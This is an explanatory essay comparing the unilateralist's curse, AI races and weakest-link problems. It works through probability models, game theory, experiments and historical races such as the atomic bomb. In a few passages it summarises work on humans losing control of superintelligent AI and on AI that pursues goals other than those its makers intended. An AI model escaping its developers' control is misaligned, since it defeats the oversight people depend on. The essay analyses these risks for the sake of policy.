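# How the unilateralist's curse differs from AI races and weakest-link problems

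## Three reasons one developer may go ahead when it should not

The unilateralist's curse, the race and the weakest-link problem are three models of how a group of companies or states can end up with a dangerous technology that most of them did not want. The unilateralist's curse results from honest misjudgement, when several well-meaning developers each assess a risky step for themselves and the most optimistic of them takes it. In a race, a developer cuts precautions to save time because it gains from being first. In a weakest-link problem, precautions protect nobody unless everyone takes them, so a developer that doubts the others has little reason to be careful alone. Writers on AI policy often use one of these names where another fits better, partly because all three can end with somebody building or releasing a harmful AI system.

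An *initiative* here is a step, such as training or releasing a dangerous model, whose effects fall on everyone. An *actor* is a developer, company or state that can take that step on its own. *Restraint* means not taking the step, or taking it only with full precautions.

### Five laboratories

Suppose five laboratories have each finished a powerful model, and releasing any of these models would do more harm than good. Four laboratories hold back and one releases its model. At least three different reasons could explain why it went ahead.

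Perhaps all five laboratories want only what is best for everyone. Each tests its model and estimates what a release would do. The tests are imperfect, so the estimates vary around the true value. Four are negative and one is positive. The laboratory with the positive estimate releases its model in good conscience. The gap between its estimate and the true value is an *estimation error*, and without that error it would have held back.

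Alternatively, all five laboratories may know the risk exactly, but the first to release will take most of the customers and investment. Each fears that a rival will release first, leaving it to suffer the same harm without the commercial gain. So one of them releases. A better risk assessment would not have prevented this. A promise of restraint from the other four might not have helped either, since having no competitors would make it easier for the remaining laboratory to win the market.

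In the last version the laboratories again know the risk, but none of them thinks the prize is worth it. Each would withhold its model if it could be sure that the others would too. Without that certainty, a laboratory that holds back alone expects to lose customers without protecting anyone. When it hears that a competitor is about to release a model, it releases its own, even though the rumour may be false. The laboratory lacks *assurance*, meaning good reason to believe that the others will also hold back. Nate Sharpe describes this situation in *What if we just didn't build AGI* (2025), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum: everyone might privately agree that rushing ahead without safety guarantees is madness, yet nobody wants to be the one urging caution while others surge ahead. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as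 people can.) Sharpe also lists money and military supremacy among developers' motives. Those belong to the race, so the essay describes both problems.

### Some terms from economics and game theory

An *externality* is an effect of a choice on other people that the chooser ignores. The usual example is a factory that pollutes a river and pays nothing to the people downstream. An AI catastrophe would harm the developer too, but this shared exposure does not remove the problem. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows this with a model of two players racing to AGI. Each player counts only its own loss from a catastrophe, D, while their combined loss is 2D. With five laboratories and the rest of the world exposed, each laboratory counts an even smaller share of the total loss. The well-meaning laboratory that misjudged its model did count the effects on everyone,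 but estimated them incorrectly.

Game theorists describe a conflict like the race by listing what each side gets from every combination of choices. Two of the laboratories might each score the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst): 4 for releasing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 2 for release by both, and 1 for holding back while the other releases. Releasing scores one point more whatever the other laboratory does: 4 against 3 if the other holds back, and 2 against 1 if it releases. Both therefore release and get 2 each, though they would each have got 3 if both had held back. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all cooperated. Release by both is also a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Joint restraint is not an equilibrium,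 since either laboratory could go from 3 to 4 by releasing. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use the prisoner's dilemma in *Against racing to AGI* to lay out the case for racing, which they then attack.

Swapping the two top scores makes joint restraint worth 4 and releasing alone worth 3. Restraint is now the best response to restraint, but release is still the best response to release. The game therefore has two equilibria, and which one the laboratories reach depends on what each expects of the other. This game represents the distrust story, and it differs from the race only in those two scores. Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon found a similar switch in a two-player model from 2025, where mutual restraint becomes a stable equilibrium once the harm from AI that escapes its makers' intentions exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan objects that the players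 in that model choose before the race begins, whereas a developer already in a race takes its rival's acceleration for granted.

Finally, safety from a catastrophe is a *public good*, which economists define as a good that a supplier cannot restrict to particular consumers (it is not "excludable") and that is not used up when people enjoy it (it is not "rivalrous"). The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* applies these two criteria to AI. If the five laboratories all hold back, people who did nothing to help are as safe as everyone else, and their safety does not reduce anyone else's.

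### Motive and arithmetic

Most discussions of such cases mix two questions. The first is why an actor goes ahead. It may have misjudged the initiative, it may gain from being first, or it may distrust the others. The second is how the actors' separate choices combine to produce an outcome. Sometimes a single actor can bring the outcome about. Sometimes the outcome depends on the total of many small contributions, as with safety research that all developers share. Sometimes it requires every actor to take part, so any one of them can block it.

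The answers to these questions vary independently. The table gives an invented example for each combination.

| Why the actor does it | One release is enough to cause harm | The total of all contributions counts | One refusal is enough to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A laboratory releases because it underrates the danger | Laboratories fund too little shared safety research because they underrate the need | A state rejects a good treaty because it underrates the benefit |
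| Gain from being first | A laboratory releases to take the market | Laboratories trim safety research to save time | A state rejects a treaty that would cost it its lead |
| Distrust | A laboratory releases because it expects a rival to | Laboratories withhold their share because they expect others to | A state rejects a treaty because it expects others to cheat |

All three stories about the five laboratories belong in the same column, because one release is enough to cause the harm, so safety requires restraint from all five. The common remark that "the least cautious actor decides" is correct for this column, but it does not explain why that actor was the least cautious. The laboratory could have been wrong, ambitious or afraid, and somebody who knows only that there was a release and that it was enough cannot tell which. The three structures therefore look alike, and it is easy to switch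 from one to another without noticing.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), which introduced the curse, supports treating actors' motives separately from the number of actors needed to go ahead. The paper begins with cases where one actor is enough. In one example, each of twenty nations could cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one judges that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and sprays, so the temperature drops for everybody. The paper also applies the term to "spoiler" cases, in which one actor can stop something that requires everyone, such as a treaty that every signatory must ratify. The most pessimistic estimate then decides the outcome, and the group does too little instead of too much. Both kinds of case involve honest error, but they differ in how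 many actors must agree to go ahead.

Any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution. Bostrom and colleagues think that some vetoes presumably reflect national interests, while others may reflect a different estimate of what the resolution would do for the common good. The voting rule is the same in either case, so we cannot tell from the rule which reason was behind a given veto.

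A developer may also go ahead for reasons other than these three. It may want the harm. Or it may agree with everyone else about the probabilities but care more about faster medical progress than about a small chance of disaster. The unilateralist's curse describes this second case poorly, because its model assumes that the initiative has one true value, which actors estimate well or poorly. It is hard to determine empirically how much real developers disagree about facts and how much about values, and calling their disagreement "estimation error" would assume the answer without evidence.

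### Whether the curse is a collective-action problem

In a collective-action problem, individually reasonable choices leave the group worse off than joint action would. Whether the unilateralist's curse counts as one depends on how strictly one interprets that definition.

On the broad reading, the unilateralist's curse counts as a coordination failure. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which analyses labour markets and AI governance as coordination failures, includes Pareto-inefficiency among its conditions, meaning that some other available outcome would leave at least one party better off and none worse off. The well-meaning laboratories meet this condition reasonably well. If they had combined their five estimates before anyone acted, the four negative estimates would probably have outweighed the one positive estimate, and everybody would have been better off by the standard they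 all share. The race is, if anything, the less certain fit. *The Tragedy of Productivity* concedes that an actor that believes it will win might prefer racing to a cooperative outcome that limits or shares its advantage. The reply is that no actor knows in advance that it will win, and that the race threatens the eventual winner too.

Many writers, though, mean something narrower, a conflict between what is good for each actor and what is good for all. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* refers to people "with different interests" and contrasts building common AI platforms, where individual and collective interests mostly align, with competitive races, where they diverge. The curse involves no such conflict. Bostrom and colleagues state that self-interest does not cause the risk in their model, since every actor is working for the common good and they disagree only about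 what serves it.

The earlier working paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), *The Unilateralist's Curse*, explains in a note that if all the actors share one measure of success and must follow the same rule for when to act, the best such rule is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no actor can do better by departing from it. By contrast, the best joint policy in the prisoner's dilemma is not an equilibrium, because each laboratory gains a point by breaking it. Well-meaning laboratories that understood their situation would not be tempted to break a common rule, but they might still fail to find one or to see that they needed one. In another note, the working paper treats self-interest as a separate source of bad decisions, which can arise either because an actor's own interest differs from the common good or because the actor overestimates its own gain.

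Mistakes can also cause collective-action problems of the narrower kind, which makes those problems harder to tell apart from the curse. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that they sometimes come from mistaken beliefs about the expected value of cooperating and defecting. For example, a company may think it must cut corners to survive when it would benefit from joint caution. The company misjudges what cooperation is worth to itself, whereas the curse requires a developer to misjudge what the initiative is worth to everyone. The paper also treats distrust as making these problems worse, because companies that distrust each other are less likely to expect their cooperation to be returned.

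### How the structures merge in print

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) ask how a contest between the United States and China could end with humanity losing control of AI. They start with competitive pressure. Worry that a rival might turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage could drive otherwise responsible actors "to cut corners", and although regulation can sometimes check such pressure, they write, it has trouble doing so across borders. They then raise a separate problem, which is that even those who try to act responsibly are likely to "disagree about what is safe". Here they invoke the unilateralist's curse, which they describe as a situation where whoever takes the least care decides for everyone. They also consider a single actor who proceeds with "malevolent intent" and gains a decisive advantage,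 or who fails to make the system pursue the goals its makers intended.

Within a few lines, the cause changes from fear of losing to honest disagreement and then to ill will. In all three cases, one actor is enough to bring about the outcome. Rendall and colleagues seem to use "unilateralist's curse" mainly as a name for situations with that feature. Near the end of the paper, they describe a "flipside" of the curse, in which a single state solves the problem of controlling advanced AI and shares the solution, and other states adopt it. One actor is enough there too, although nobody has misjudged anything.

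None of this weakens their argument much. They warn that a rival could overtake the United States, that the contest could trigger a war, and that humans could lose control of superintelligent AI. The first two dangers do not depend on the passage. The third requires only that some of the listed causes are real, because a hurried contest makes each of them more dangerous. They recommend working on AI safety both alone and with others, and avoiding provoking a race that China does not yet appear to be running. They add that China may feel compelled to join if talk of a race spreads, which is close to the explanation based on distrust. The distinction would matter when choosing which safeguard to build first, since better risk estimates do little for an actor that already knows the risk.

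Tan merges the structures more thoroughly, by presenting an equation about rival developers as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse. In Tan's model, a developer that thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's has an additional reason to deploy first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. The premium is the harm from a catastrophe multiplied by how much higher the developer believes its own chance of a safe outcome is than its rival's. If the developer puts the harm at 100 units and its own chance of a safe outcome ten percentage points above the rival's, the premium is 10 units.

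Tan's model describes a different mechanism from the curse. Bostrom and colleagues assume that the value of an initiative does not depend on who undertakes it, so the two chances of success are equal and Tan's premium is zero. Greater danger also has opposite effects in the two models. In the curse, with errors of a given size, it is less likely that anyone will mistake a more harmful initiative for a good one. In Tan's model, a worse catastrophe makes a developer that believes it is the safer one more willing to deploy. That belief can be an honest mistake, since if two rivals each think they are safer than the other, at least one is wrong. But the mistake is about who would be the safer winner, and it does harm by giving a developer another reason to race.

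## How honest error produces too much action

Bostrom and colleagues turn the story of the well-meaning laboratories into a simple probability model. Its inputs are the true value of the initiative, the typical size of the actors' estimation errors, and the number of actors. From these we can calculate how often a group with good intentions will do something harmful.

### The model

Let V be the initiative's true value to everyone, which is negative if the initiative does more harm than good. None of the N actors knows V, so each estimates it, and each estimate equals V plus a random error. The errors are independent, so one actor's error doesn't help predict another's. Each actor goes ahead if its own estimate is above zero and holds back otherwise. If even one actor goes ahead, the initiative has its full effect.

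Suppose that V = −1. An actor then goes ahead only if its error is greater than +1, since any smaller error leaves the estimate below zero. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no greater than x. One actor holds back with probability F(1), or F(−V) in general. Because the errors are independent, all N actors hold back with probability F(−V)^N, and the chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead is

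1 − F(−V)^N.

Bostrom and colleagues assume that the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of them lie between −1 and +1. F(1) is then 0.841, so a single actor wrongly goes ahead 15.9% of the time. Two actors both hold back with probability 0.841 × 0.841, or 0.708, so the risk that at least one goes ahead is 29.2%. The table shows the risk for larger groups and for actors who estimate more accurately.

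| Number of actors | Errors with standard deviation 1 | Errors half as large | No error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 4.5% | 0% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 8.8% | 0% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 10.9% | 0% |
| 10 | 82.2% | 20.6% | 0% |

(Bostrom and colleagues write that the risk passes 50% at four actors. The exact figure is just short of that.)

The actors want the same thing in every column, and only the accuracy of their estimates changes. If they make no errors, each sees that V is −1 and nobody goes ahead, however many actors there are. This is the clearest difference between the curse and the race, where a laboratory that knows the risk exactly may still release its model.

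The more harmful an initiative is, the less likely it is that someone will mistakenly go ahead with it. With five actors and a standard deviation of 1, the chance that at least one acts is 84% for a mildly harmful initiative (V = −0.5) and 11% for a much worse one (V = −2). Multiplying each probability by the harm gives an expected loss of 0.42 at V = −0.5, 0.58 at V = −1 and 0.22 at V = −2. So the expected loss is highest when the harm is about as large as a typical error. This is reassuring about catastrophes only if actors' errors are small compared with the harm, and they may not be for a technology without precedent.

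As the number of actors grows, the risk that at least one of them acts by mistake approaches certainty. Bostrom and colleagues give one exception in their 2013 working paper. If errors have an upper limit and the harm exceeds it, nobody can make a mistake big enough to think the action worthwhile, and the risk is zero for a group of any size.

### What makes the most hopeful actor decisive

Each of the twenty nations could cool the planet by spraying sulphates. With V = −1 and the same errors as before, the chance that at least one of them sprays is 97%. On average, about three of the twenty would favour spraying, so the nation that acts need not be greedy or unusually reckless.

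The actors in the model need not be biased. Their estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. Bostrom and colleagues treat a general tendency towards optimism as a separate problem, because it could lead even a lone actor to do something very harmful. A general tendency towards pessimism would offset the curse for a while, but the risk would still grow with the number of actors as long as large enough errors remained possible.

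Honest error produces too much action because the highest estimate in the group determines whether anyone acts. The highest of five estimates is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the truth, and the highest of twenty is 1.87 above it. If an initiative's true value is −1, the most optimistic of five actors will therefore, on average, estimate a small positive value. The mean of all five estimates would be positive only 1.3% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result on voting, which they summarise as showing that a group's average judgement becomes more reliable as the group grows. The highest judgement, however, becomes less reliable as more people are added.

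Auctions have the same feature. The highest bidder wins and tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value, which economists call the winner's curse. But bidders want the item for themselves, so the same error appears with the opposite motive. *Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (2021) uses a model by the economists Eyster and Rabin that attributes the error to the bidders' reasoning. Bidders correctly predict how others will bid but neglect, wholly or partly, the link between those bids and what the others know about the item.

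Actors in the unilateralist's curse neglect something similar. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that informal discussions often treat the curse as a collective-action problem for altruists in general, when the result holds only for altruists who naively follow their first impression. In the post's example, researchers are deciding whether to publish a risky paper. Publication is equally likely to be good or bad, and each researcher privately forms an impression that has a fixed chance of being correct, say 75%.

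If one of five such researchers has a favourable impression, her choice matters only if none of the others publishes. If the others follow their impressions, their silence means that all four had unfavourable ones. With four impressions against hers, the probability that publication is good falls to 1 in 28, so she should stay silent. It is therefore not a Nash equilibrium for everyone to follow their own impression. It is also not an equilibrium for everyone to stay silent whatever their impression, because she would then learn nothing from the others' silence and should trust her own judgement.

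The post's solution is for researchers with a favourable impression to publish only some of the time, or about 15% of the time in a group of fifteen. A harmful paper then appears in about 43% of cases, compared with 99% if everyone naively follows a favourable impression, but a good paper goes unpublished about 18% of the time. Perfect reasoning removes over half of the risk without any change in motives, but it can't make up for the information that the researchers don't share.

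### How people behave when they share a goal

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence on whether people reason in this way, from eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with 847. Some experiments presented scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges. In others, members of the public played games for money. In all of them, everyone able to impose an event on the group had the same goal but different information about whether the event would serve it.

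Baldava describes the rules in *Unilateralist*, a computer replica of one of the games. One of two boxes, A or B, holds a reward. Each player receives a private hint and the probability that it is correct, then decides whether to open box B. The whole group gets box B if even one player opens it, and box A otherwise. A player who is 60% sure of B would be right to open it when playing alone, but in a large group it would be better to leave the decision to somebody with a stronger hint.

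Lewis and colleagues found that people often imposed an event that looked only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might have known more. People also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, so they sometimes held back from an event that seemed desirable. This partly offset the first tendency, but they still imposed too often overall, though less so when only a few people could impose and they knew the stakes were high.

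We think this is good evidence that the mechanism operates without rivalry, since the experimenters ruled out conflicting goals by design. It is weaker evidence about companies, because a laboratory's leaders can consult experts for months and responsibility may affect an organisation differently from a person deciding alone. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* cites a study of US federal auctions by Hendricks and colleagues (2003) in which firms' bidding was impressively rational, so experienced organisations may sometimes avoid this kind of error. The original model also leaves out the fear of blame, a motive that concerns the actor's own position but here happens to protect everyone else.

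Independence is probably the assumption that AI developers satisfy least well. Laboratories read the same papers and may rely on the same arguments. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs one such argument, the AI researcher Yann LeCun's case that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. He expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative messages much as spam filters block spam, countermeasures to follow each breakthrough as they have in the past, and new techniques to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive advantage. A laboratory that accepted this reasoning in good faith would put a higher value on releasing its model. If the reasoning is wrong, every laboratory that accepted it is wrong in the same direction.

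Adding actors raises the risk less when their errors are shared. If all five actors made exactly the same error, they would behave like a single actor, and the risk at V = −1 would be 15.9% instead of 57.8%. But they would learn nothing from comparing their estimates, because all five would be the same.

### When one refusal is enough

The model also applies when any one actor can block a good action. Suppose that five states must all ratify a beneficial treaty (V = +1) before it takes effect. Each state estimates the treaty's value with the same errors as before and refuses if the estimate is negative. Each wrongly refuses 15.9% of the time, so the chance that at least one blocks the treaty is 57.8%. Bostrom and colleagues describe such spoiler cases as formally equivalent to the original case with the sign reversed.

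Because of this symmetry, requiring unanimous consent reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If all five laboratories had to approve a release with V = −1, they would wrongly approve it about 1 time in 10,000, but they would wrongly reject a release with V = +1 57.8% of the time. If any one of them could act alone, the two figures would be swapped. Which rule is better depends on how common good initiatives are compared with bad ones, how large the gains and losses are, and whether mistakes can be undone. A wrongly blocked release can still go ahead later, while a dangerous model is very hard to withdraw once its developer has published its files. That favours unanimity for some steps, although delay can also do harm if the initiative is a vaccine or a safety measure.

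*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about organisations that campaign on behalf of possibly conscious AI systems, describes a spectrum from letting anyone act alone to requiring consensus. In one of its examples, any two advocates can start a political movement that most of the others consider premature, so a small minority still decides for the group. With ten actors, V = −1 and the usual errors, requiring two of them to agree lowers the risk that the action goes ahead from 82% to 49%.

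The essay also counts the curse as a special case of a negative externality, broadly defined as any harm that actors impose on others without their consent. This harm is easier to prevent because the actors share goals. An organisation that learns that nine others disagree has a reason to change its mind, whereas a polluting factory already knows that the people downstream object and pollutes anyway.

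Research on committees mostly supports the worry about unanimity. In *A rationale for unanimity in committees*, the economists Breitmoser and Valasek (2017) report that earlier theory and experiments had found unanimity to be a poor rule for combining members' information. They describe an exception, which arises when members care about the result but also face personal consequences for how they vote. Under majority rule, such a member can avoid an uncomfortable vote and hope that the others will carry the decision. A consensus rule spreads the responsibility equally, which can encourage members to share honestly what they know. But this exception depends on a private stake, meaning something an actor itself gains or loses apart from the effect on everyone. The pure curse involves no private stakes, so the exception gives little reason to trust unanimity there.

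### The good that lone actors have done

If the model is right, we might expect history to be full of harmful lone initiatives. There are some. Bostrom and colleagues cite Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859 and reportedly said that a few of them "could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. (He also looked forward to hunting them, so even this case is not one of pure public spirit.)

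But lone actors have also done a lot of good, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge. Their "principle of conformity" tells well-meaning actors to become less willing to act alone, but they write that it is unclear whether following it would have made history better, since much progress came from people whose contemporaries opposed them. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the US war in Vietnam. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought a leak would do no good, so they would have voted against it. In the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues add Galileo, who under their principle should perhaps have obeyed the Catholic Church, and they call this implication embarrassing.

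In *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, Hornbein (2020) argues the point much more strongly. His examples include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm. He argues that conformity, loyalty and the punishment of dissent already discourage people from acting alone, and that a general principle of conformity would discourage them further. He thinks anyone who wants others to hold back should argue from specific harms.

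Bostrom and colleagues reply that lone successes may be easier to remember than lone failures. They also suggest that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the American public. Their main reply is that the curse may be real and still have done good on balance. If people in the past were far too deferential, a bias towards lone action would have brought them closer to the right amount of lone action. In the 2013 version, they add that where people are still too deferential, removing the curse without also reducing deference could make matters worse.

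We find the main reply convincing, and the model supports it even if actors don't defer too much. Suppose the true values of initiatives follow a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation 1, so that good and bad initiatives are equally common. Five naive actors then produce an average gain of about 0.21 per initiative, compared with zero if nobody ever acted and 0.28 if only one of the five could act. So a world under the curse can do much better than a world without initiatives and still do worse than it could with the same information. A good historical record is evidence of the gain over inaction, but it doesn't measure this shortfall, which is what the curse is about.

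Some of the celebrated cases also fall outside the model. A commenter on *The unilateralist’s curse is mostly good* points out that the model assumes a shared idea of the common good, which Galileo and the Church arguably lacked, and that many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. The assumption also fails for Tubman and the slaveholders. Petrov fits better, since he and his superiors presumably both wanted to avoid a war started by mistake, but he came closer to spoiling an initiative than to starting one. These cases are strong evidence against telling people to defer to the majority, but they don't show much about how often people who do share a goal act on a mistaken estimate.

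Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the argument but doubts that it matters everywhere. He thinks a single city is unlikely to start cooling the planet over everyone else's objections, because states would negotiate first and share their estimates. He also thinks a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. The curse matters where there are no such checks, as with rare but extreme risks, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He places future AI in all three groups. Extreme risks also provide little data, so actors must rely on theoretical models and their estimates differ more.

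Some of Armstrong's own examples, however, mix honest error with other causes. He describes researchers who made flu viruses more dangerous in the laboratory and then defended their work, partly because competition for research positions and funding obliged them to. Better estimates alone would not remove that private stake. He also notes that states built the institutions he relies on in order to solve coordination problems, and that these institutions help with honest error because negotiators exchange information. An institution can therefore reduce the curse even if its founders had a different problem in mind, and we cannot tell from its success which problem it solved.

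The most important objection to the distinction between the three structures may be a brief remark near the end of Hornbein's post. He thinks that in fields that call for particular caution, such as weapons technology, people already understand the dangers and altruists acting alone are "at most a minor factor". If he is right, the curse is still a separate mechanism, but rivalry or distrust would explain more of the cases that matter most. He offers no evidence for this, and the experiments by Lewis and colleagues cannot settle it because all their participants had the same goal.

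## How the wish to be first produces risk

If Hornbein is right that honest error plays only a minor part in the most dangerous fields, rivalry is the most likely alternative source of risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) uses a small mathematical model to show how rivalry can lead to disaster. Much of the later work on AI races builds on this model.

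### Trading safety for speed

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the winner builds its AI.

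μ determines how much a team can improve its chance of winning by dropping its precautions. Doing so adds at most one point to the team's score. One point rarely changes who wins if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but it often does if they range from 0 to 1.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. The variable e is *enmity*, or how much a team loses when another succeeds first. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

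Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams are then in the same position and choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it on average, and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so each extra chance of winning is worth the difference, se. The expected gain is therefore ε × se/μ. But the team has also made its own project riskier by ε, which matters if it was going to win anyway, so the expected loss is ε/n. The teams have no reason to change their safety when the gain and the loss are equal:

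se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

If the formula gives a number above 1, the teams take full precautions.

With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of s = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose s = 0.2, and the risk is 80%. If enmity among the five falls to 0.2, they all choose full safety and the risk is zero. In this model, a race is dangerous only when enmity multiplied by the number of teams is greater than μ.

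The two teams gain nothing from the risks they take. If both took full precautions, each would win half the time and never cause a disaster, for an average payoff of 0.5. In equilibrium each still wins half the time, but half of those wins end in disaster, so the average payoff is 0.25. Neither team can fix this alone, because if both were taking full precautions, a team that cut its own by 0.01 would gain 0.01 from its better chance of winning and lose only 0.005 from the added danger.

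Each team accepts a known risk because of what it would lose by finishing second. No team has made an estimation error, so combining their risk assessments would change nothing. The race also differs from the unilateralist's curse when there is only one developer. In the race model, a team with no competitors takes full precautions, but a lone actor can still go ahead with a harmful initiative by mistake.

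In both models, danger usually grows with the number of actors, which is one reason people confuse them. But an extra actor changes the others' behaviour only in the race, where it makes every other team more reckless. Each team is then less likely to win without taking extra risks, so it has less to lose by making its own project riskier, while the value of pulling ahead is the same.

### What rivals know about each other

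In the model, rivals often behave less safely when they know more about each other. Armstrong and colleagues compare the case above, where nobody knows any team's capability, with one where each team knows only its own and one where all capabilities are public. The table shows the average risk for two teams, calculated from their formulas.

| Enmity and range of capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
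|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, μ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

For the first row, suppose that the two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2. If each team knows only its own capability, its equilibrium safety level is half that capability. The stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.75, and the risk is 25%. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team knows that its rival can reach a score of 1.2 by dropping every precaution. To match that score, the stronger team has to lower its safety level to 0.3, the size of its lead, so the risk is 70%.

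Public information reduces risk when the gap between the teams is large. If the weaker team's capability is 0.4 instead of 1.2, the leader can take full precautions and still win, so the risk falls to zero. Under private information the risk would have stayed at 25%, since the leader wouldn't have known how far ahead it was. Public information is still worse on average in the first two rows, because close contests, where it raises risk, are common enough to outweigh this benefit. At lower enmity and with a small μ, public information is better on average, as the last row shows.

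When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can also lower the risk, though it usually raises it. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the formula gives a risk of 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

Teams that don't care who wins are safe when nobody knows any capability and when all capabilities are public. With private information, however, the risk doesn't fall to zero as enmity does. For two teams with μ = 1, it falls only to one third. A weak team wins only if its rival is weaker still, so it risks little by cutting precautions. Even a team that hardly minds losing then has a reason not to fall behind a weaker and more reckless one. This resembles Tan's saviour premium, although here the stronger team is right to think it is safer.

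Armstrong and colleagues call their result an information hazard, meaning that spreading true information does harm. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) limits this result considerably by dropping the assumption that the highest score always wins. In its model of two states, a lead only improves the odds of winning, by an amount that depends on a parameter called decisiveness. When decisiveness is 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning. At 6 the chance is 65%, and at 50 it is 99%. As decisiveness grows without limit, the model approaches the original one.

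Emery-Xu and colleagues find that risk is usually higher in more decisive races, because each cut in safety then does more to improve a state's chance of winning. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. In their main illustration, with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, this happens above a decisiveness of 6. Below that, two evenly matched states have less reason to cut precautions when they learn how close they are, and the benefit of discovering a large gap outweighs the harm. Whether openness about AI capabilities is dangerous therefore depends on how much a small lead affects the outcome, which is hard to measure in advance. In both models, the states are never worse off if they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, though real developers can hardly choose to know so little.

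They also consider races in which the loser's work can cause a disaster too, for instance because both states run dangerous tests. Suppose that overall safety is the average of the two states' levels, enmity is 1 and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability. Each state then chooses half as much safety as before (unless the race was so mild that it had safety to spare), because half the benefit of its precautions now goes to making its rival's victory safer, and at that level of enmity it places no value on a rival's victory.

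### Evidence from past races

The atomic bomb is the most common example. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody knew how much extra effort would help, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the American and British governments believed they could build the weapon. Spending on the Manhattan Project reached 0.4% of US national income by 1944. The physicist Edward Teller had feared that a test could ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was improbable, but some worry remained when the government went ahead. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

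Einstein's remark concerns his misjudgement of how close the rival was, which strengthened the reason to race. The unilateralist's curse involves a different kind of error. The missile race of the 1950s followed a similar course to the one Einstein described. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing intercontinental missiles, apparently hoping that the United States would see itself as hopelessly behind and give up. He didn't back up the claim, but the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 it had more than 1,000.

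Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast this with the launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, which showed publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. The United States gave its own delayed satellite programme a higher priority and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa, however, kept its nuclear programme hidden and had six weapons by 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals.

These cases fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it, so they don't test it much. The danger is also not always the one in the model, which is that competitors make their work less safe in order to finish sooner. The main risk of the missile race came from having more missiles, and it is less clear that American engineers made each missile less safe to save time. The history of the bomb is closer to the model, since the government had an identifiable safety concern and a reason to hurry.

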